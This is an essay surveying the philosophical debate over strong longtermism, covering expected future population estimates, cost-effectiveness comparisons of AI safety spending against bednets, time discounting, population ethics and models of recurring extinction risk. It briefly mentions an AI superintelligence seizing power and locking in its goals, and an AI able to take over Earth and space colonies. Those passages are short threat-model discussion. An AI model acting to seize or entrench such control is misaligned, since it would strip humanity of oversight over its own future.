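1. The expected number of people who will live in the future is enormous.
2. A person's well-being matters equally whenever he or she lives.
3. Some of the things we can do now would have effects that last into the far future.
4. The best of these would do many times more expected good than the best ways of helping people in the near future.

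An example shows how the thesis follows. Suppose that we could do at most 1 unit of good in the near future, and that we could do 100 units of good in the far future without causing harm in the near future. An option at least 90% as good as the best must then be worth at least 90 units. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future.

#### How many people?

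Greaves and MacAskill take their population figures from Toby Newberry. They count as people any of our descendants, including digital ones, who have at least our moral status.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
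| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The first row is based on the assumption that humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species. The largest scenarios dominate any average, because even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, while a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the total.

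Greaves and MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴ expected lives. They also test their argument with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The restricted estimate is the fairest test, since someone who finds the larger scenarios fanciful can still accept it.

#### Effects that last

Most of what we do probably has no predictable effect a thousand years later. The washing-out hypothesis, as Greaves and MacAskill call it, is that nothing we do has such an effect. They answer it by pointing to what they call persistent states, conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly never evolve again. If we can make the world less likely to enter a bad persistent state, the benefit does not fade.

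Their other example is a world controlled by an artificial superintelligence that either seized power or was given it by a dictator. It would not age and could copy itself, so its goals might shape civilisation for as long as civilisation lasted. The population could be huge, so the main question would be how well people lived.

If we don't yet know how to influence the far future, we could pay for research or save money until a good opportunity arises. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out over 200 years, and by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that a critic must not only show that we have no way to influence the far future today, but also be nearly certain that we never will.

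#### What the money buys

For the near future, they use insecticide-treated bednets as their standard. These save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the expected number of future lives from $100 spent on reducing existential risk. (For AI, the figures are the equivalent in lives saved.)

| Spending | Total cost | Restricted estimate | Low estimate | Main estimate |
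|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking asteroids, up to 2012 | $71 million | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | $250 billion | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety research and policy | $1 billion | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of extinction from a pandemic in the next century at 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion would reduce it by 1%, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Each $100 therefore reduces the chance by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ lives gives about 0.02 expected lives per $100.

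Every option in the table beats bednets on the main and low estimates, but only two do on the restricted estimate, and one of those is an asteroid survey that has already happened. Anyone who rejects the larger populations must therefore rely on the figure for AI, which has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that spending $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much such spending achieves.

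Their assumptions leave a lot of room for error. On the restricted estimate, spending on AI would still match bednets if $1 billion reduced the risk by only 1 in 400 million, which is 4,000 times less than they assume. They calculate that AI spending would do less good than bednets if both the risk and the share of it that $1 billion removes were only 0.001%. They consider that combination unreasonable, but say the issue is contentious. They wrote when few people worked on AI safety, and they are not sure the argument would hold if far more money were going to the best longtermist projects.

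The comparison also leaves out the far-future effects of bednets. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) answer the question in their title, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, with "not in standard population models". A simple model shows how this could be true. Suppose that population always grows in proportion to its current size, with no upper limit. Saving one person in every 10,000 today then makes every later generation larger by one part in 10,000, which is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. In this model, $100 spent on bednets increases the whole future population by about 3 × 10⁻¹² of its size, while $100 spent on AI reduces the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹², so bednets are about three times as cost-effective.

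The effect disappears if the population eventually reaches a fixed limit, as it does in Newberry's scenarios, because humanity would reach that limit with or without the extra people. If there is no limit, the far future would still matter most, as strong longtermists claim, but saving lives today might be one of the best ways to improve it.

### Does it matter when people live?

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, states the second premise, that the moral importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens". People who reject it favour pure time discounting, which gives well-being less weight simply because it occurs later.

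Economists also discount for other reasons. An extra $100 will probably do less for our descendants if they are richer than we are, and a benefit planned for the year 3000 is worth less if there may be nobody alive to receive it. Someone who accepts the second premise can agree with both points, since neither gives less weight to a person's well-being because it comes later.

The best argument for pure discounting starts from partiality. Most of us think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps it is also acceptable to care more about our contemporaries than about people in the distant future. Another argument is that, without discounting, the living might have to make almost unlimited sacrifices for small but permanent improvements. If our actions could affect infinitely many people, the total value of their consequences may also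 be infinite or undefined, and discounting can make it finite. Bostrom admits in a note that it is unclear whether utilitarians can deal with this problem without some compromise.

The trouble with a constant annual rate is how quickly it compounds. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as

- 2.7 deaths in 100 years' time
- about 21,000 deaths in 1,000 years' time (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 20,959)
- about 1.6 × 10⁴³ deaths in 10,000 years' time.

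At a discount rate of 1% a year, the deaths of eight billion people a thousand years from now would count about as much as 380,000 deaths today. Suppose that a government must choose between two ways to bury toxic waste. One will kill a single worker this year, and the other will certainly kill 20,000 people in a thousand years. At the same discount rate, the government should choose to kill the 20,000. By the same reasoning, someone living a thousand years ago should have cared more about one of her neighbours than about 20,000 of us. It is very hard to see how a difference in dates could justify this.

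Partiality doesn't support a constant annual rate either. A parent might give her own child ten times as much weight as a stranger, but she has no reason to care less about strangers with each year that separates them from her. If we gave our contemporaries 1,000 times as much weight as people in the far future, $100 spent on AI would be worth 0.1 lives instead of 100 on the restricted estimate, which is still four times as much as the same sum spent on bednets.

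Pure discounting at 1% a year would defeat the argument. With a steady population, the entire future would count for only as much as about 100 years at full value. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives, and $100 spent on AI would be worth 0.01 lives, less than the 0.025 from bednets. A much larger future would not help if it began late enough. The 10³⁸ lives that Bostrom thinks a single century could contain would count for less than one life today if that century were 10,000 years away. His remark in *Astronomical Waste* that some discounting would not change his conclusion can be true only if the rate is extremely low or falls over time.

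Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument needs a rate of almost exactly zero. They report that nearly all moral philosophers favour a zero rate, but that only 38% of economists did in a survey of experts on discounting. Most of the experts who advise governments on such questions therefore did not endorse the premise. The philosophers have the better argument, because each of the respectable reasons for caring less about later people either should be counted in the probabilities or supports something other than a constant annual rate. The problem of infinite value is real, but discounting would be a strange way to solve it, because it can imply that 20,000 future deaths matter less than one death today.

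### How much follows?

Even if all four premises are true, they may not change very much of what people do. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, separate a modest conclusion from an ambitious one. Minimal longtermism is the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct much more towards reducing existential risks from technology, for reasons concerning the far future. Expansive longtermism goes further in three respects:

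- **Methods.** On the minimal view, reducing those risks directly may be the only good way to improve the far future. On the expansive view, there are many very different ways.
- **Decisions.** The minimal view may apply only to a few important choices. On the expansive view, effects on the far future largely determine which option is best in nearly all decisions.
- **Resources.** The minimal view might call for less than 2% of the world's income. On the expansive view, the far future would still matter most even if more than half of that income already went towards improving it.

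Greaves and Tarsney think that the standard argument supports only minimal longtermism, and that the case for the expansive view is much more speculative. They are right about the standard argument, because all the examples in Greaves and MacAskill's table concern particular catastrophes, and the cost estimates apply only to the next dollars spent. Funders would presumably take the cheapest opportunities first, so the estimates cannot show what the trillionth dollar would achieve.

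In setting out the standard argument, Greaves and Tarsney give a typical low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and say that only about 10⁸ (100 million) of them will occur in the next hundred years. The second figure looks too small, since eight billion people are already alive. If it were 10¹⁰ instead, the next century would still contain only one millionth of the total.

Indirect methods are harder to assess. Better education might produce voters who demand safer policies and scientists who can carry them out. Faster economic growth might shorten the period in which humanity has dangerous technology but poor protection against it. But it might also bring powerful AI sooner, before the people who control it have better values. Greaves and Tarsney cannot tell whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk overall.

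They suggest that if only direct work on technological risks helps, talking about those risks would be more informative than talking about longtermism. A donor who sets out to "improve the long-term future" might otherwise pay for a hopeless project because it sounds similar to a valuable one. The minimal view also makes longtermism much less demanding. A government could spend 2% of its country's income on preventing catastrophes and leave the rest for other purposes, and nobody would need to think about the next million years when making everyday decisions.

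## Whether possible future people count and what is owed to them

In the argument from the size of the future, a good life that never begins counts as a loss, but it is hard to say who loses. Suppose a virus made everyone permanently infertile and did no other harm. The eight billion people now alive would live out their lives, though many would miss having children or grandchildren, and the last would die in a little over a century. A man who dies at thirty is worse off than if he had lived to eighty, but the trillions who might have lived later would never exist, so none of them would be worse off.

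In 2022, the philosopher Kieran Setiya objected to MacAskill's popular book, arguing that extinction is terrible for the people it kills but that the absence of future people does not make it any worse. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, quotes his claim that "the extra lives don't make the world a better place, all by themselves", but doubts that the objection takes us as far from longtermism as Setiya hopes. Steele later wrote a chapter on the same subject for *Essays on Longtermism*.

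### Adding people and replacing people

If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, and this affects no one else, most of us don't think they have made the world worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse in itself.

Now suppose the couple know that any child of theirs would have a disease that causes constant pain and an early death. Most people think the couple must not conceive. The misery in a bad life seems to be a reason not to create it, but the happiness in a good life doesn't seem to be a reason to create it. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Steele captures both intuitions by treating the creation of any life at or above zero as neutral, where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

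Other choices affect which people will exist rather than how many. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen describes a woman called Hiroko who has a mild infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and her child will be able to see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness lowers well-being. Many people think Hiroko should wait. The non-identity problem is that waiting would not help the blind child, who would never exist, because a different child would be born a year later.

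Large policies have the same effect on a larger scale, because they change who meets whom and when they have children. Suppose a government adopts a policy of cheap energy that leaves everyone in the year 2400 much poorer. If none of those people would have existed under the alternative, the policy is worse for none of them, and on a strict person-affecting view it has done them no harm, which is very hard to believe. Parfit's solution was that if the same number of people will live either way, it is better if they live better lives, whoever they are. Someone can accept this and remain neutral about how many people there will be.

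### The price of each view

The total view handles Hiroko and the energy policy easily, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 80, have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth 1, have a total of 1,000 billion, so the second population is better on this view. The view also implies that enough extra lives of that kind could make up for any loss to people now alive.

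Even on the total view, extinction is bad only if the future would contain more good than bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that Parfit leaned towards thinking it would, but also cites writers who doubt it, some because of how people treat animals.

A person-affecting view with the asymmetry has a worse problem, because it might imply that extinction would be good, as well as denying that it deprives anybody of a life. However well things go, some future people will have terrible lives. If those lives count against continuing humanity and the far more numerous good ones don't count in favor of it, the best outcome for future people is that none exist.

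Neutrality avoids this only if good lives can somehow offset bad ones. It also cannot mean that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If adding someone with a life worth 4 and adding someone with a life worth 5 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be equally good, but the second is plainly better. Steele reports general agreement that neutrality must instead mean that the worlds with and without the added person are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good.

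Broome showed that this makes neutrality "greedy". Steele illustrates the point with numbers, to which the names here are an addition.

| World | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Never exists |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | Never exists |

A and B differ only in Cara's existence, so they are incommensurable, and so are C and D. C is better than B because the same three people have more total well-being and share it equally.

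Suppose we move from A to C, so that Ben loses a point and Cara comes into existence. C cannot be worse than A, because A would then also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. So Ben's loss has not made things worse. If we move from D to B instead, Ben gains a point and Cara comes into existence. B cannot be better than D, because C would then also be better than D, which neutrality also rules out. So Ben's gain has not made things better.

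Broome thinks that climate change will greatly alter the number of people who ever live, and that if we accept neutrality, we would therefore have to call it "probably not bad, but neutral". Steele notes that some versions of neutrality are less greedy, but she expects the same problem to arise with extinction. Parfit's three outcomes were peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Under neutrality, we can't say that the second war is far worse than the first because of all the lives that never begin. But peace and extinction also contain different numbers of people, so they too are plausibly incommensurable, even though everyone now alive would much prefer peace. Steele finds this consequence more disturbing than the demands of longtermism.

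She concludes that opponents of longtermism should attack its factual claims, such as that we can predictably change the far future. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, reaches a similar conclusion by proving that anyone who rejects longtermism whatever the facts must give up other attractive principles. Both are probably right that no theory of population offers an easy way to avoid longtermism. Neutrality still has a more modest use, though. If two outcomes are incommensurable, we can choose between them on other grounds, and we have a very good reason to avoid an outcome that would kill eight billion people.

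### What remains without the extra lives

The views agree about more than the dispute over extinction suggests.

| View | Deaths of people now alive | Quality of future lives, if their number is fixed | Terrible future lives | Extra good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Bad | Matters | Bad | Good |
| Strict person-affecting view | Bad | Matters only for people who would exist either way | Bad only if we add the asymmetry | No value |
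| Neutrality, with Parfit's claim about equal numbers | Bad, though extra lives can obscure it | Matters | Bad | Neither better nor worse |

Most reasons to prevent a miserable dictatorship therefore still hold if we give no weight to adding good lives, as do the reasons to prevent astronomical suffering. The case for preventing extinction is weaker, but how much weaker depends on the size of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI put the risk at 0.1% and assume that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. On those figures, the money would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each, which is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the risk were 10% and the same sum removed a hundredth of it, each life would cost $125. A writer at Cold Takes, a blog popular among effective altruists, is unsure whether unborn lives count but still gives priority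 to such risks because he thinks they are so large.

Caring only about people now alive can also favour taking risks. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for existing people to launch superintelligent AI. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to extend this to 1,400 years. If launching carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

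(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, or below a third if the technology added only 20 years. Bostrom also considers waiting for better safety research, but in most of his scenarios the best delay for existing people is at most a few years, because people die while they wait.

The total view can imply the opposite. Suppose that launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting 50 years would cut this to 5%. If people die at a steady rate that matches Bostrom's remaining life expectancy of 40 years, fewer than a third of those now alive would see the later launch. People now alive can expect an average of 1,120 more years if the launch happens now and about 410 if it happens later. On the total view we should still wait, for the reason Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste*: cutting the risk by 15 percentage points matters far more than avoiding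 a 50-year delay.

Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work, and his figures depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. A longer life expectancy also may not be worth the gamble. At a risk just below 97%, everyone would almost certainly die at once, with a small chance that everyone would instead live for centuries. Many people would refuse, even though it would slightly raise their life expectancy. But his paper does show that a person-affecting view does not necessarily favor caution.

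### Is the best option also a duty?

Even if preventing extinction would do the most good, it might not be a duty. Most people think we may keep some of our income for ourselves, and that we must not kill one person to harvest organs for five. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from what is best to what we ought to do with a stakes-sensitivity argument. Its main premise, which Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle, is that when enough value is at stake, such permissions and prohibitions become insignificant and we ought to do whatever is best. Lying is normally wrong, for example, but not when it saves ten people from a murderer. Greaves and colleagues add that longtermist efforts require little sacrifice from us compared with the good they do.

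Mogensen thinks the principle is false, though he accepts for the sake of argument that the best options are those that are best for the far future. He uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should free him however many viewers it annoys. Yet each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so with enough viewers the total at stake can be as large as we like.

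Mogensen argues that, with enough viewers, letting Jones suffer would be a better outcome than freeing him. It would be better to spare a large number of people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, and better still to spare a much larger number a pain slightly milder than that. If we continue for long enough, we reach the annoyance of missing a match. Mogensen denies that the same chain shows we *ought* to let Jones suffer, because "ought to do rather than", unlike "better than", need not carry over from one link to the next.

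The case shows that the Stakes Principle does not hold universally, but it is of limited help with extinction, because future people stand to gain or lose much more than an hour of football. Mogensen agrees, and bases his main argument on the case of Hiroko.

Mogensen compares Hiroko's choice with two others. If she could have only a blind child or no child, she would be free to have the child. If she could have a sighted child or no child, she would be free to have none. He asks why it should then be wrong to have a blind child when she could have had a sighted one. He thinks anyone who says she may not conceive now must explain why, though he doesn't claim to have proved that she may. It isn't enough to say that waiting would be better, since having a happy child might also be better than having none, and nobody thinks she must do that.

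One possible explanation is that some duties are conditional. A passer-by may refuse to enter a burning building, but if she goes in and could carry out two children as easily as one, she shouldn't leave one behind. Perhaps Hiroko needn't have a child, but if she has one she should choose the better life. But the child left in the fire has a complaint, and nobody would have a complaint against Hiroko if she chose the worse life, so the analogy works only if we can have duties that we owe to no one in particular.

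Higher stakes would not obviously change Mogensen's verdict. If Hiroko is permitted to conceive without waiting once, she is presumably permitted to do so each time she faces the choice, and over enough repetitions the value lost would be as great as anything at stake in the far future. Her case may even be too favourable to longtermists, because most people think it matters that the child would lack a normal ability. Few think a woman must delay pregnancy to have a child with better than normal eyesight, and the far future may hold more choices of that kind, between people who are well off and people who are even better off.

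Mogensen distinguishes between reasons that justify and reasons that require. The chance to save a life at great personal risk can justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but it cannot require anyone to take the risk, even someone who would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. On what he calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of a possible person can likewise justify having a child who will be a burden on others, but it cannot require anyone to have one. In an extended version, the misery of a bad life does create a requirement. Because good lives can justify allowing some bad ones, the extended view does not imply that humanity ought to die out.

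Mogensen applies this to efforts to make future people better off and does not discuss extinction in detail, but the view seems to imply that preventing extinction for the sake of happy future lives would be admirable, though not obligatory. The view also permits choices that are harder to accept. Suppose we could make our own lives slightly more comfortable by ensuring that everyone born after 2400 has a short, sickly life that is only just worth living. If the policy also changes who is born, then under the Non-Requiring View we have no duty to refuse it for their sake. Many people will think this counts against the view more than Hiroko's case counts in its favour.

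### When numbers don't settle the matter

Another objection is that future people have claims on us, but we can't always add those claims up. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, distinguishes two kinds of view behind this objection. On a non-aggregative view, we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many weaker claims are on the other side. On a partially aggregative view, we can add up claims only if they are close enough in strength. For example, saving ten people from severe disability might outweigh saving one from death, but preventing any number of headaches could not.

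Heikkinen imagines that Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over several centuries. On either kind of view, she should save the life. In a second case, Sarah can give $1 million to about a thousand extremely poor households in Uganda, or to AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the poor households have the stronger claims, because a tiny chance of a benefit supports a much weaker claim than a certain benefit does.

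He defends this way of treating chances with a case adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all get the same vaccine, and there are two to choose from. The first gives every child a 1% chance of dying. The second will certainly kill 10,000 children whom doctors can already identify by a gene. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the first vaccine seems clearly better because no child has to accept certain death for the sake of the others.

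Preventing extinction seems to have the weaknesses of both longtermist options. Heikkinen finds it plausible that coming into existence benefits a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does. Any one project also has only a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill replied in 2019 that people can have a duty to act even if the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny. For example, someone in wartime Britain might have been obliged to fight, and citizens may be obliged to vote. Heikkinen answers that partially aggregative views can allow for this. On these views, small benefits can create a duty when nothing weightier competes with them, but someone who passes a drowning man on the way to vote should stop and save him.

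Mogensen makes a better reply. If certain benefits always came first, we would have to save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a whole population against a disease that would kill trillions. Heikkinen accepts that this would be absurd, so he treats the strongest claim as only one consideration among several. He also stipulates that Sarah's donation to AI research has a higher expected value, but not overwhelmingly so. This concedes a lot, because longtermists claim that the difference *is* overwhelming. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, money for AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. The objection also looks weaker once we include the people who would die in the catastrophe, since their claims are as strong as anyone's.

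Still, Heikkinen is right that longtermists cannot assume that every moral view supports them. He advises them to argue against these theories rather than accommodate them, partly because it is hard to think of a longtermist project that offers anyone in the far future a large and certain benefit.

### Reasons that do not depend on counting lives

Some people want to prevent extinction for reasons unrelated to how many happy people there could be. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who rejected Parfit's approach and proposed that we think of humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for a more just society, scientific knowledge and better art. Extinction would leave this project unfinished. Adams's idea gives people who care about the project a strong reason to continue it, but that reason may not justify every sacrifice. It also gives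 no obvious reason to prefer a future with a trillion people to one with ten billion if both would achieve the same things.

Bostrom also suggests that we may have a custodial duty to preserve what earlier generations left us and pass it on. On this view, extinction would be a kind of betrayal, and causing it ourselves would be especially wrong. The duty to protect against natural hazards is probably weaker. A trustee must not burn down the house in her care and should insure it against fire, but she need not spend the family's whole income on insurance.

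Other philosophers, including G. A. Cohen and Frick, hold that we should conserve valuable things that already exist, and that humanity is one of them. Mogensen points out in his 2023 paper that this view might give us little reason to care about descendants who had become radically unlike us. It would favour protecting people much like ourselves, even if computers could one day run far more minds that were just as happy.

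Samuel Scheffler argues that our lives depend on later generations more than we realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He thinks many of the things we do would then seem pointless. A scientist might see no reason to look for a cancer cure that would take decades to find. Scheffler expects a similar loss of motivation in a world where everyone has become infertile, even though nobody dies early.

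Scheffler's argument explains why the harmless virus described at the start would be a disaster for those who caught it. But it supports only limited concern for the very long run. The cancer researcher's work is worthwhile if humanity lasts a few more generations, even if it doesn't last a million more years. We already know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, and hardly anyone gives up medical research because of it.

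There may be reasons not to care equally about everyone who will ever live. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines the strongest forms of longtermism, but that we should plausibly still do much more for the far future than we do now.

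The practical difference between these reasons and the total view is greatest when the change in risk is small. An intervention that reduced the chance of extinction this century by one in a billion would, in expectation, save eight of the people now alive, or 100,000 lives if we also count the 10¹⁴ future people in the restricted estimate. Neither Adams's project nor the duty of a custodian provides a comparable way to multiply the value at stake by the change in probability, and Scheffler's researcher would never notice the change. If an intervention instead reduced the chance from 10% to 5%, the total view and all of these reasons would support making it a very high priority.

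## Whether high risk raises or lowers the value of preventing extinction

Whether high risk raises or lowers the value of preventing extinction depends on how long the risk lasts. A higher risk this century seems to make preventing extinction more important. But if every later century is just as dangerous, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one. The argument from the size of the future is then weaker, because there is less future to save.

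Thorstad (2023) argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that high risk usually makes preventing extinction less valuable, or at best leaves its value unchanged. He accepts the total view and the use of expected value for the sake of argument, so longtermists cannot answer him by defending either one.

### The same risk in every century

Thorstad takes his simplest model from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

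*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …]

There is a quick way to find the sum. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth *V*. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
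2. Surviving it is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*.
3. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out. Removing all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) always gains exactly one century's worth of value:

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value without this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | 5*v* | *v* |
| 1% | 99*v* | 100*v* | *v* |
| 0.1% | 999*v* | 1,000*v* | *v* |

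When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but removing each percentage point is worth less because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* if it is 2%. So a higher risk doesn't change the value of our efforts if they remove a fixed fraction of the risk, but it lowers their value if they remove a fixed number of percentage points.

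Cutting the risk by a tenth is still worth a tenth of one century's lives, which is a billion lives if each century has 10 billion. But the model removes most of the advantage that Greaves and MacAskill claimed for longtermist spending. On their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent on AI safety was worth 100 lives, 4,000 times as much as the same amount spent on bednets. If the total risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth only 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, so the same $100 is worth 0.05 lives, or twice as much as bednets.

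Thorstad's result concerns the total risk. Learning that one danger is worse than we thought can still make reducing that danger more valuable. If AI accounted for 10 of the 20 percentage points of total risk, instead of the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume, and $1 billion still reduced the risk from AI by a hundredth, each $100 spent would be worth as much as saving 5 lives.

### Better centuries and lasting reductions

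Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will be alive or because they will live better. Thorstad considers models in which the *N*th century from now is worth *N*, *N*² or *N*³ times as much as the present one. The last might describe settlers spreading through space in every direction, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains:

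| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* | 60.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* | 73,505*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger on optimists' low estimates of risk than on pessimists' high ones. With linear growth the gain is *fv*/*r*, so a hundredfold increase in risk makes it a hundred times smaller. With quadratic growth the gain is *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*², and the same increase in risk makes it about 10,000 times smaller.

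Exponential growth can make the expected value infinite. At 20% risk, value would have to grow by at least 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year, forever. Thorstad considers this implausible. If income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

Our efforts might also reduce the risk in later centuries. Eliminating it for *N* centuries gains only *Nv*. Cutting it by a fraction *f* in every future century gains

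*v*/*r* × *f*/(1 − *f*)

At 20% risk, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.56*v*, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. The gain becomes astronomical only if the cut is nearly total, and hardly anyone claims to know how to make such a cut directly. Longtermists who think the present risk is high therefore need some other reason to expect it to fall.

### The time of perils

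The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some learn to control these technologies and become safe, and the others perish.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/0.0001 = 10,000*v*, so removing this century's risk gains 0.2 × 10,000*v* = 2,000*v*. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, removing this century's risk would gain only *v*.

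The danger may last longer than a century. If it lasts *N* centuries and the risk then drops to *s*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than *v*. The second term is the value of the safe future multiplied by the increase in our chance of reaching it. The table applies the formula to removing all of this century's 20% risk.

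| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 3.6*v* | 1.3*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 0.1% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 28*v* | 3.9*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 0.01% | 2,000*v* | 1,600*v* | 269*v* | 30*v* | 1.0*v* |

Preventing extinction therefore has astronomical value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a lot to survive, since she has a 64% chance of getting through the weekend and a long life ahead of her if she does. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does today, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

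High risk *now* can still make prevention more valuable. If the danger lasts only one century, the gain from prevention is proportional to the present risk, as most people would expect. If it lasts *N* centuries and the later future is very safe, the gain is greatest when the risk is about 1/*N* per century, or 20% for a danger lasting five centuries. Above that level, higher risk reduces the gain, because our lower chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries outweighs the benefit of having more risk to remove.

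### Reasons to expect a fall in risk

Settling space might lower the risk by ensuring that no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad agrees that it would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but on Ord's estimates those dangers make up a tiny part of the total risk. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the colonists, and an AI system able to take over the Earth could probably take over a Martian colony too. Settlements many light years apart would be harder to destroy, but they are probably millennia away. At 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving the next 5,000 years.

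In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that our species, like others, seems more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. If each of ten colonies had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about 1 in 10 million. But a war or a hostile AI could strike all of them together. Space settlement is a good reason to expect lower risk in the distant future, but it does little to show that the time of perils will be short.

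Ord places more hope in wiser institutions. He thinks of humanity as an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large fall in risk. He argues that if a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would care about only twenty times as many people, while pessimists need the risk to fall by a much larger factor. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the risk need not fall in proportion to concern. A twentyfold increase in concern might be enough to fund a safeguard that removes a danger completely.

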